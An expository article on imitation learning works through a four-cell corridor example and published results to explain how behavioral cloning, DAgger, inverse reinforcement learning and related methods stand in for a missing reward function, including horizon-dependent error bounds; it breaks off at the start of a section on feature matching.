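# The role of the reward function in behavioral cloning, inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL and learning from observation

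## What does a reward function do, and what does an imitator have without one?

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, learns a task from a record of someone else performing it. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error and receives a number after each action, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. An early success of imitation learning was ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University. In the late 1980s its neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units, learned to turn images into driving actions, and the system later drove across North America (Osa, Pajarinen et al., *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018).

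People turn to demonstrations largely because good rewards are hard to write. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, cite robotic grasping, where showing the behavior is simple but designing a reward that produces it can be hard. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, repeat an older complaint that nobody knows how large a penalty to assign to a scuffed wall or a clean fork that lands on the floor.

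Behavioral cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and learning from observation are all ways to learn from demonstrations without a given reward. They differ mainly in what they use in its place.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning both use the Markov decision process (MDP) as their mathematical model. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s' | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current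 state and action. The agent acts by a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

An example is a corridor with four cells in a row and a wall at each end. The agent starts in cell 1 and has three actions: left, walk right and run right. Walking and running both move it one cell, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The reward is 1 for each step spent in cell 4, minus 0.2 for each run, so running right while in cell 4 earns 0.8 and running right in cell 2 earns −0.2. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator, known in the literature as the expert, always walks right, even in cell 4, where the wall stops it from moving.

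The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with each later reward shrunk by another factor of γ:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Many theoretical papers replace the discount with a fixed horizon, a number of steps T after which the episode stops. The corridor has no last step, but its sum of rewards stays finite because the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10.

The expert is in cells 1, 2 and 3 at steps 0, 1 and 2 and earns no reward there. From step 3 onwards it earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …, which is 0.729 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29.

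The Bellman equation gives the same number. It splits the value of a state (the return an agent can expect from there on) into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. When the policy and dynamics are deterministic, the equation is V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γV(s'). Under the expert's policy, cell 4 leads back to itself, so V(4) = 1 + 0.9 V(4), and V(4) = 10. Working backwards gives V(3) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, V(2) = 8.1 and V(1) = 7.29.

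These values also show that the expert's policy is optimal. In cell 4, walking right is worth 10, running right 9.8, and stepping left 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. In the other cells, running loses 0.2 and going left wastes time. By the policy improvement argument that Gammelli and colleagues set out, a policy is optimal when no single change of action improves on its own values.

### Occupancy: where the agent spends its time

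The return has another form, which matters more for imitation because it pulls the agent's behavior apart from the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the paper that introduced GAIL, use a quantity called the occupancy measure. It adds up, over all time steps, the discounted probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a. They leave the total unnormalized; a factor of (1 − γ) turns it into a probability distribution:

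ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expert in the corridor is in cell 1 only at step 0, so that cell's weight is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for cell 2 and 0.081 for cell 3. The expert spends all the remaining steps in cell 4, which has a weight of 0.1 × 7.29 = 0.729. The four weights sum to 1, and all of the weight is on the action "walk right".

To recover the return, write out the expected reward at each step and add the steps up:

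expected return = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

R(s, a) does not depend on the time step, so the two sums can change places. The sum over time is then the occupancy measure, up to the factor that normalized it:

expected return = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

For the expert, this is 10 × 0.729 × 1 = 7.29 again. The policy and the dynamics now affect the sum only through ρ, and the reward is a list of weights, one for each state-action pair.

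An agent cannot have any occupancy it likes, because it can only be in a cell if it started there, moved there or stayed there. For example, cell 4's share must equal 0.9 times the combined share of the cells from which the expert enters it or stays in it: 0.9 × (0.081 + 0.729) = 0.729. Ho and Ermon note that policies correspond one to one with the occupancy measures that satisfy these constraints. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives π(a | s) for every state the agent visits.

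### Three jobs in one formula

A reward function normally does three jobs, and they are easy to run together because one formula does them all.

A reward function specifies the task. In the corridor, only the numbers 1 and −0.2 encode "get to cell 4, stay there and don't run". The reward hypothesis is the assumption that rewards can always specify the task, because every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some scalar signal. Abel and colleagues prove that it fails for some tasks if the reward may depend only on the current state, action and next state. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the designer will accept any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. No such reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, because any reward that makes the three equally good makes the fourth just as good. (Such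 a reward does exist if the acceptable policies only have to beat the bad one, without being equally good.) The limit does not apply to a single expert with a fixed action in every state, because a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the expert, and 0 otherwise, always makes that expert optimal.

The reward function also supplies the training signal. Abel and colleagues call this role "bread crumbs", and credit the distinction to earlier work by Jonathan Sorg and others. The corridor's true reward provides little of this signal, since an agent that wanders between cells 1 and 3 never learns that cell 4 gives a reward. A designer could add 0.1 for each step in cell 2 and 0.2 for each step in cell 3. This would probably speed up training, and the best policy would still be to walk right.

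The reward function also scores the result. The small extra rewards the designer added should not count toward that score, because nobody wanted the agent in cell 3 for its own sake.

The best reward for training an agent can be very different from the reward used to score it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) simulates a bird foraging on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead ends. A worm sits at the far end of one row, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears in another row. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it, and it plans as though what it sees were the whole state of the world. The designers score the bird by an objective reward of 1 per worm. When the bird learned from that reward directly, it averaged 0.0000086 per step, or fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Acting at random averaged 0.0060, or about 1,200 worms. The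 bird did best, averaging 0.0745 or nearly 15,000 worms, when it learned from an internal reward that gave a little for eating and much more for actions it had not tried recently. An agent without the bird's limits, which kept track of the places it had already searched, averaged 0.1153.

A learner can therefore do well by the true reward while optimizing something else, at least when its abilities are limited. This is encouraging for imitation, but Sorg and colleagues found their internal reward by trying many candidates and measuring each by the objective reward, which an imitator doesn't have.

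### The problem with the reward removed

In the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) write the imitator's problem as MDP\R, an MDP without its reward function. The states, actions and dynamics remain, though the learner may not know the dynamics. Instead of R, the learner has demonstrations, usually sequences of states and actions. A demonstration from the corridor would begin (1, walk right), (2, walk right), (3, walk right), (4, walk right). It doesn't show that cell 4 gives a reward, and it would be the same if the penalty for a run were 5 instead of 0.2.

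The true reward still exists, however, and it still does the scoring. Foster and colleagues describe the learner's aim as performance close to the expert's on a reward function that it never observes. The usual measure is the imitation gap, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define as the expert's expected return minus the learner's. In terms of occupancy it is

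imitation gap = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₐ [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)] R(s, a)

where ρ_E belongs to the expert and ρ to the learner. If the two occupancies match exactly, the gap is zero whatever R happens to be, and this is why imitation without a reward is possible at all. When they don't match, the damage depends on numbers the learner cannot see. Suppose a learner in the corridor always runs right. It passes through the same cells at the same times as the expert but pays 0.2 at every step, a discounted total of 2, so its return is 5.29 and its gap is 2. If running were free the same behavior would have no gap, and if each run cost 1 the gap would be 10.

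A small gap means that the learner is about as good as the expert, but the expert may not be good. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, including a bad one, in which case a learner could even outperform it and have a negative gap. Xu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the expert is "soft-optimal", meaning that it picks actions at random but favors those that lead to higher returns. Inferring the expert's goal from its behavior requires some assumption of this kind, while copying the behavior does not.

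Measuring the gap requires a known reward, which real applications of imitation often lack. Experimenters therefore choose tasks that have one and hide it from the learner. Ho and Ermon used nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure move, each with a published cost function (a reward with its sign reversed). They ran reinforcement learning on the true costs to create experts, recorded the experts' behavior, and trained imitators on the recordings alone. They then used the true costs to grade the imitators on a scale where the expert scores 1 and a random policy scores 0. The corridor's runner would score about 0.56 on that scale, since an agent that picks among the three actions at random has a return of about 2.71. If a method outputs a reward function, experimenters can first optimize a policy for the learned reward and then grade that policy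 by the true one, as described in *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions.

The true reward is often only partly hidden. According to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), most of the literature assumes it is available for choosing hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training. The paper calls this unrealistic, since anyone who had the reward could train on it directly instead of imitating. The true reward can also decide when to stop training. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) reports one comparison in which the experimenters pick each method's best policy using only quantities available during training, such as the method's own loss, and another in which they use the true reward to decide when to stop early. Scores obtained with the reward's help are probably a little higher than they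 would be without it.

### What each family uses instead

Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to minimize a surrogate loss, which penalizes the policy for failing to predict the expert's recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then runs reinforcement learning on it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes IRL as a way to learn why the expert acts, and other methods as ways to learn how. GAIL trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and rewards the policy for pairs that look like the expert's. In learning from observation, the demonstrations show states without actions, so the method either infers the missing actions and copies them or scores the learner on the states it reaches.

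The families also differ in how much the learner must interact with its environment. Behavioral cloning can learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction as they had used to train the experts on the true cost function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's catalog of methods includes both online and offline examples of IRL and of learning from observation.

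| Family | Data needed | Interaction with the environment | What replaces the reward | What is left after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Expert's states and actions | None | A surrogate loss on the expert's actions | A policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Usually the expert's states and actions | Usually a lot, because reinforcement learning runs inside the method; some versions use fixed data | A learned reward | A reward function, and a policy optimized for it |
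| GAIL | Expert's states and actions | A lot | The output of a discriminator that keeps changing with the policy | A policy, and the last discriminator |
| Learning from observation | Expert's states only | Usually some | Inferred actions, or a score on observed states | A policy, sometimes with a model that infers actions or a discriminator |

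## What does behavioral cloning minimize in place of the reward?

Behavioral cloning breaks the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs, takes each state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and trains a policy to predict the answers. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, also called the log loss:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over the N recorded pairs. The loss is 0 if the policy gives probability 1 to every recorded action, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches 0. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the loss can instead be the squared error ‖π(s) − a‖², which Foster and colleagues describe as the original cloning objective. Behavioral cloning is still widely used in robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues,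 2026) gives the same log-loss formula, although the policy is now usually a large generative model.

The reward appears in neither formula. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, suppose the task has a true cost C, between 0 and 1 per step. They define ℓ as "the observed surrogate loss function we minimize instead of C". One example is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. Cloning minimizes the average surrogate loss over the states the expert visited. How much this reduces the true cost depends on which mistakes remain and what happens after them.

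### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Two imperfect learners in the four-cell corridor both walk right 90% of the time in every cell. The rest of the time, one runs right and the other steps left. Every recorded action is "walk right", and both learners give it probability 0.9, so both have a cross-entropy of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

Their true returns differ widely. The runner incurs a penalty of 0.2 on a tenth of its steps, which lowers its return by 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2. The learner that steps left reaches cell 4 later and sometimes leaves it. Solving its four Bellman equations gives a return of 6.22, which is 1.07 below the expert's 7.29.

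Changing the true reward changes these losses but not the surrogate. The table adds two altered corridors, with the same demonstrations as the original. In one, each run reduces the reward by 5. In the other, any step left drops the agent into a pit with no reward and no way out.

| Learner | Cross-entropy | Return lost | Return lost if a run costs 5 | Return lost if a step left leads to the pit |
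|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right 10% of the time | 0.105 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Steps left 10% of the time | 0.105 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 4.49 |

Squared error does separate the two learners, but by how far their actions are from the expert's, not by the penalties they incur. If the three actions are velocities of −1, 1 and 2, a run differs from the expert's action by 1 and a step left by 2, so the expected squared errors are 0.1 and 0.4. That order happens to be right in the original corridor but is wrong in the one where a run has a penalty of 5.

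The surrogate also weights each state by how often the expert was in it. A demonstration of 100 steps contains one pair from cell 1 and 97 from cell 4. A learner that steps left in cell 1 and right everywhere else agrees with the expert on 99 of the 100 pairs. But it starts in cell 1 with a wall on its left, so it never moves. Without discounting, the expert earns 97 over the 100 steps and this learner earns nothing.

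### Why errors compound

The stuck learner is close to the worst case that theory allows. Ross and colleagues cite a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy over T steps, and let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal argument for this bound that follows the learner up to its first mistake. For an expert with one fixed action in each state, a slightly fuller version goes as follows:

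1. Let εₜ be the probability of a disagreement at step t, in the states where the expert would be at that step. The average of the εₜ is ε, so their sum is Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would have done, and so it meets the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
3. From that step on, the demonstrations may say nothing about where the learner is. It can pay at most 1 more than the expert on each remaining step, or T − t + 1 in total.
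4. The expected extra cost is at most Σₜ (T − t + 1) εₜ. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, this is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake affects. Suppose the learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and gets no reward from its first error onward. On average, it loses 4.9 steps' worth of reward over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. The stuck learner, with ε = 0.01 and T = 100, loses 97, close to the bound of 100.

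The true cost enters this argument only in the third step, as the assumption that no step costs more than 1. The discounted version has the same form. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, first show that the learner's occupancy differs from the expert's by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average difference between their action probabilities. Turning a difference in occupancy into a difference in return costs another factor of 2R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward. Together these give

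imitation gap ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × (average difference in action probabilities)

For both learners that err 10% of the time in the corridor, the right-hand side is 2 × 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 20, while their actual gaps are 0.2 and 1.07. A bound that uses only the largest possible reward has to be large enough to cover a corridor with a pit, even when the actual corridor has none.

### Recoverability and DAgger

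A tighter bound must account for how much harm a single mistake can do. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over for the rest of the episode, compared with letting the expert act throughout. Foster and colleagues call it the recoverability parameter. In the corridor, the worst single mistake is a step left in cell 3, which is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 instead of 9, so u is 1.71. With the pit, u is 9. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to the horizon, because one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode.

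To use u, Ross and colleagues replace the expert with the learner one step at a time. Start with the expert acting throughout. Then let the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each change alters a single action, taken in a state that the learner itself has reached. The change costs nothing if the learner and the expert agree there, and at most u if they don't. Adding up the T changes gives

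J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε′

ε′ is the rate of disagreement in the states the learner visits, whereas ε is the rate in the states the expert visits. The stuck learner has an ε of 0.01, but its ε′ is 1 because it spends the whole episode in the one cell where it is wrong.

Cloning minimizes ε and has no control over ε′. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, goes after ε′ directly:

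1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations, as in cloning.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.
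5. At the end, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

DAgger keeps the same surrogate loss and changes only the states on which it measures that loss. Suppose the corridor had one more cell, to the left of the start. The expert never goes there, so no demonstration shows how to leave it. Once a learner entered that cell, DAgger would add the cell to the data with the label "walk right".

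The guarantee comes from online learning theory, which studies learners that face a new loss in every round. In DAgger, this loss is disagreement with the expert in the states that the current policy reaches. For suitable (strongly convex) losses, retraining on all the data so far does almost as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight, whose average loss is ε_N. At least one of DAgger's policies must do no worse than the average, so after roughly uT rounds one of them satisfies J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_N plus a constant. If mistakes are easy to recover from, the penalty grows in proportion to T rather than T². Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat the earlier approaches on both.

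DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in states the learner reached, which is expensive or impossible in many applications. Its loss also ignores how serious each mistake is. A later algorithm, AggreVaTe, accounts for this by having the expert report how much worse each action would be. Foster and colleagues note that existing guarantees for such methods show only that they do no worse than DAgger, but also construct a case in which the extra information helps by an arbitrarily large amount.

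### With log loss, the horizon penalty can disappear

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is often too pessimistic. They counted the episodes in which the learner makes any mistake, rather than the mistakes per step.

The simplest case shows why this helps. Let Π be the policy class, the set of policies that training can produce, and suppose that the expert's own policy is in it. This assumption is called realizability. Suppose also that every policy in the class is deterministic. Some policy in the class then matches all n demonstrations from start to finish, and cloning can find one that does. Could it have picked a bad one? A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of episodes would match n demonstrations by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With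 |Π| policies to choose from, a lucky match becomes unlikely once p exceeds roughly log|Π|/n. So the chosen policy goes wrong in at most about that fraction of episodes, and if the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the imitation gap is at most about

R log|Π| / n

log|Π|/n bounds the error rate per episode, without a factor of the horizon T. The older analysis applied this bound to the error rate per step, then multiplied by T to bound the error rate per episode.

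Log loss extends the result to policies that choose actions at random. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so minimizing the summed log loss finds the policy that makes the recorded episodes most likely. By standard statistical theory, the learner's distribution over episodes is then close to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

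The bound can still depend on the horizon T through either R or log|Π|. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T. The size of log|Π| depends on whether the policy shares its parameters across time steps. The corridor has three actions in each of four cells, so there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and log 81 is about 4.4. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ policies, and the logarithm is about 439. The bound does not depend on T when the total reward has a fixed range and the steps share parameters. It grows linearly in T if one of these conditions fails and quadratically if both do. Nearly all practical systems share parameters, since they use one network for every step.

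Foster and colleagues also show that when each step can earn a reward of up to 1, no method can generally guarantee a gap smaller than order T/n, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does and every mistake is easy to recover from. Interaction can still help with particular policy classes, especially those that share no parameters across steps. Stochastic experts are harder to imitate. With them, the gap shrinks only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

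Other losses also work when log loss's assumptions hold exactly, as the deterministic argument above shows, but log loss better tolerates imperfect training. If training leaves a small 0-1 loss, the horizon penalty returns. For the stuck learner, one wrong answer in 100 was enough to lose everything. Log loss would have detected this error, because it is infinite for a policy that gives probability 0 to a recorded action.

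### The experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always earned 1. As the horizon grew, the imitation gap hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs to learn from.

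Two other tasks gave weaker results. The gap grew slightly with the horizon in a simple driving game, and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the clear growth to longer strings of brackets requiring a more complex policy. They cite as evidence that the expert network's weights grew larger with the horizon.

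In a Walker2d run with log loss, the loss on held-out demonstrations predicted the policy's reward well. With squared error, it predicted reward less well, and some policies with nearly the same loss earned quite different rewards.

Each imitator in these tests had the same network architecture as its expert, so realizability held by design. The tests are good evidence that the horizon penalty is avoidable under the theory's conditions. They are weaker evidence about a robot that learns from a person, because the robot may not be able to run any network that can represent the person's policy.

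### The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues

Four years earlier, Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a result that seems to contradict this. With |S| states and N demonstrations, every imitation method has a gap of at least order |S|T²/N on some task, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it during N episodes. Plain cloning achieves the same rate, so DAgger cannot improve on it in this worst case.

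The proof relies on states that do not appear in the learner's training data. The data don't show what the expert would do there or where the learner's own actions would lead, and the task constructed for the proof penalizes the learner for this until the end of the episode.

The two results agree under the same assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at every time step, so what the learner finds out about a state at step 5 doesn't help it in the same state at step 6. They also allow a reward of up to 1 at each step. These are the two conditions under which the bound of Foster and colleagues is also quadratic. The worst case also involves mistakes that are hard to undo. If mistakes are easy to undo, querying the expert does help a learner whose policy shares no parameters across steps.

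Rajaraman and colleagues showed that knowing the dynamics also makes it possible to get past the T² barrier. Their method, MIMIC-MD, copies a deterministic expert in the states that appear in the demonstrations. In other states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions that bring the learner's state distribution close to the expert's. Its gap grows no faster than T^1.5, and it needs no reward and no help from the expert beyond the demonstrations.

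### Continuous actions

The argument about whole episodes assumes that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when choosing among three buttons but not when setting a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from n exact samples. The learner can get within about 1/n of the right answer on average, but its expected 0-1 loss is 1 because it is almost never exactly right.

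Small errors can then do far more damage than the T² bound suggests. Simchowitz and colleagues study smooth, deterministic experts in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. Even there, for any method that learns only from demonstrations and outputs a similarly simple policy, there are tasks on which the error in use is at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell them apart. The corrections that keep one world stable make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert.

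This lower bound covers every method that uses only the demonstrations, including versions of inverse reinforcement learning that never interact with the environment. It would hold even if the learner had the true reward function, because the learner still wouldn't know the dynamics. But the bound describes the worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

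Several remedies leave the surrogate loss almost unchanged. The most popular is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. For unstable systems, they add noise to the actions the expert executes but record the actions it intended, so the demonstrations show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. In a simulated running task, this single round of data collection did about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

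Lazzati and colleagues tested why chunking works in practice, using 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time, based on an observation from several steps earlier, did as well as chunking or better, so shortening the effective horizon cannot be chunking's main benefit. People's actions were easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier, and acting on older observations also reduced compounding error. On other tasks the delay wasn't enough, and part of the benefit came from learning to predict each action from observations at many different delays, which works like averaging several models.

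Another option is to round continuous actions to a finite set and use log loss again. Rounding introduces an error that more demonstrations do not remove, but Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Realizability can also fail because the learner's network is too small or because it sees less than the expert. The best available policy then has some error that no amount of data removes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives an example in which log-loss cloning multiplies that error by a factor proportional to the horizon T. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that a factor of order √T is unavoidable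 in the worst case for any learner that must pick a policy from the given class. This amplification depends partly on how error is measured. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) finds none when it measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that log loss minimizes, though by that measure the best available policy may already have an error that grows with the horizon.

Noise in the demonstrations causes a different problem, because cloning also copies the expert's slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that sometimes acts at random, and a learner that must do as well as the expert would without the slips. If each action is a slip with probability 0.1, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 has no slips. They prove that the number of demonstrations the learner needs grows exponentially with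 the horizon, even if it knows the rate and distribution of the slips. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially. These results are consistent with the earlier one by Foster and colleagues, where the learner only has to match the expert that produced the data.

A learner that cannot represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent how good each action is. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, built an algorithm called OVI on this idea. OVI queries the expert as DAgger does, but fits a value function and uses it to choose actions. It never observes a reward. In tests on simulated control tasks, it achieved higher reward than both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gap when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also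 prove that the queries are necessary, because fixed demonstrations alone are not enough in general, even when the learner can represent the expert's value function.

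## What reward does inverse reinforcement learning recover?

IRL takes the expert's actions and the dynamics as given and looks for a reward function that the behavior maximizes, whereas behavioral cloning copies the actions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) justify this approach by assuming that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", an assumption on which they say the whole field of reinforcement learning rests.

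### Which rewards make the expert optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P_E be the table of transition probabilities when the expert acts, and P_a the table when the agent takes action a in every state. The expert is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

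(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The product (I − γP_E)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy, because those values satisfy V = R + γP_E V. Multiplying the list by P_E gives the expected value of the next state after the expert's action, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same for action a. The condition therefore requires that no single action leads to a better next state than the expert's does. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action in a state.

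This excludes few rewards, as five candidates for the corridor show. The last column gives the smallest difference, across all cells, between the value of the state reached by moving right and the value of the state reached by moving left.

| Reward in cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | Values under the expert's policy | Smallest difference | Expert optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
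| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0, 1.5, 0, 1 | 8.64, 9.6, 9, 10 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | No |

The first two rewards pass because they make every policy optimal. The fourth passes even though it puts a higher reward on cell 2 than on cell 4. An agent can stand still only against a wall, so it can collect the reward of 1.5 in cell 2 at most every other step, and walking on to cell 4 is still best.

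Running right leads to the same cell as walking right, so the left side of the condition is 0 for running right, whatever R is. A reward that depends only on the state therefore cannot make walking right better than running right.

Rewards on state-action pairs can, but they leave even more freedom. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a recipe for all of them in problems with a fixed horizon. Its discounted version is

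R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − A(s, a)

where V can be any function of the state, and A is zero for the expert's action and any non-negative penalty for the others. The corridor has 12 state-action pairs, and the recipe has 12 free numbers: four values and eight penalties. The demonstrations put limits on these numbers but do not fix any of them.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. More data would not solve it, because even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note. Conventions about the reward's scale help only a little. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes the all-zero reward but not the constant one. An IRL method therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidate rewards.

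### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most clearly separates the expert from the alternatives. The Gradient's 2018 tutorial *Learning from humans* describes the two parts of their objective. The first favors a large gap between the expert's action and the next best action, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the gap can't grow without limit. The second subtracts a coefficient λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favors rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming can solve this problem efficiently.

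This example uses the corridor without the option of running, caps rewards at −1 and 1, and measures each gap by the difference in the value of the next state. For the reward "1 in cell 4", the gaps in the four cells are 0.81, 1.71, 1.9 and 1, a total of 5.42. Putting −1 in each of the other cells doubles the total to 10.84, so inverse reinforcement learning recovers that reward if λ is 0. If λ is between 2 and 5.42, each −1 adds less to the total than λ subtracts, and the method recovers "1 in cell 4". If λ is above 5.42, it recovers the all-zero reward. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so the differences in the recovered reward come from the experimenter's choice of λ.

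The method fails when running is allowed. Running always ties with walking, so the gap to the next best action is zero in every cell, and any positive λ again gives the all-zero reward.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey comparing IRL with a related field of economics, describes a result by Ramachandran and Amir that makes the built-in preference explicit. They showed that the maximum-margin reward is the most probable reward for an observer who believed beforehand that most rewards are close to zero. The survey also repeats an objection by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that maximum-margin methods require the expert to beat every alternative by a fixed margin under a single reward, even though real experts make mistakes and care about things the features leave out.

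### Matching the expert's feature counts

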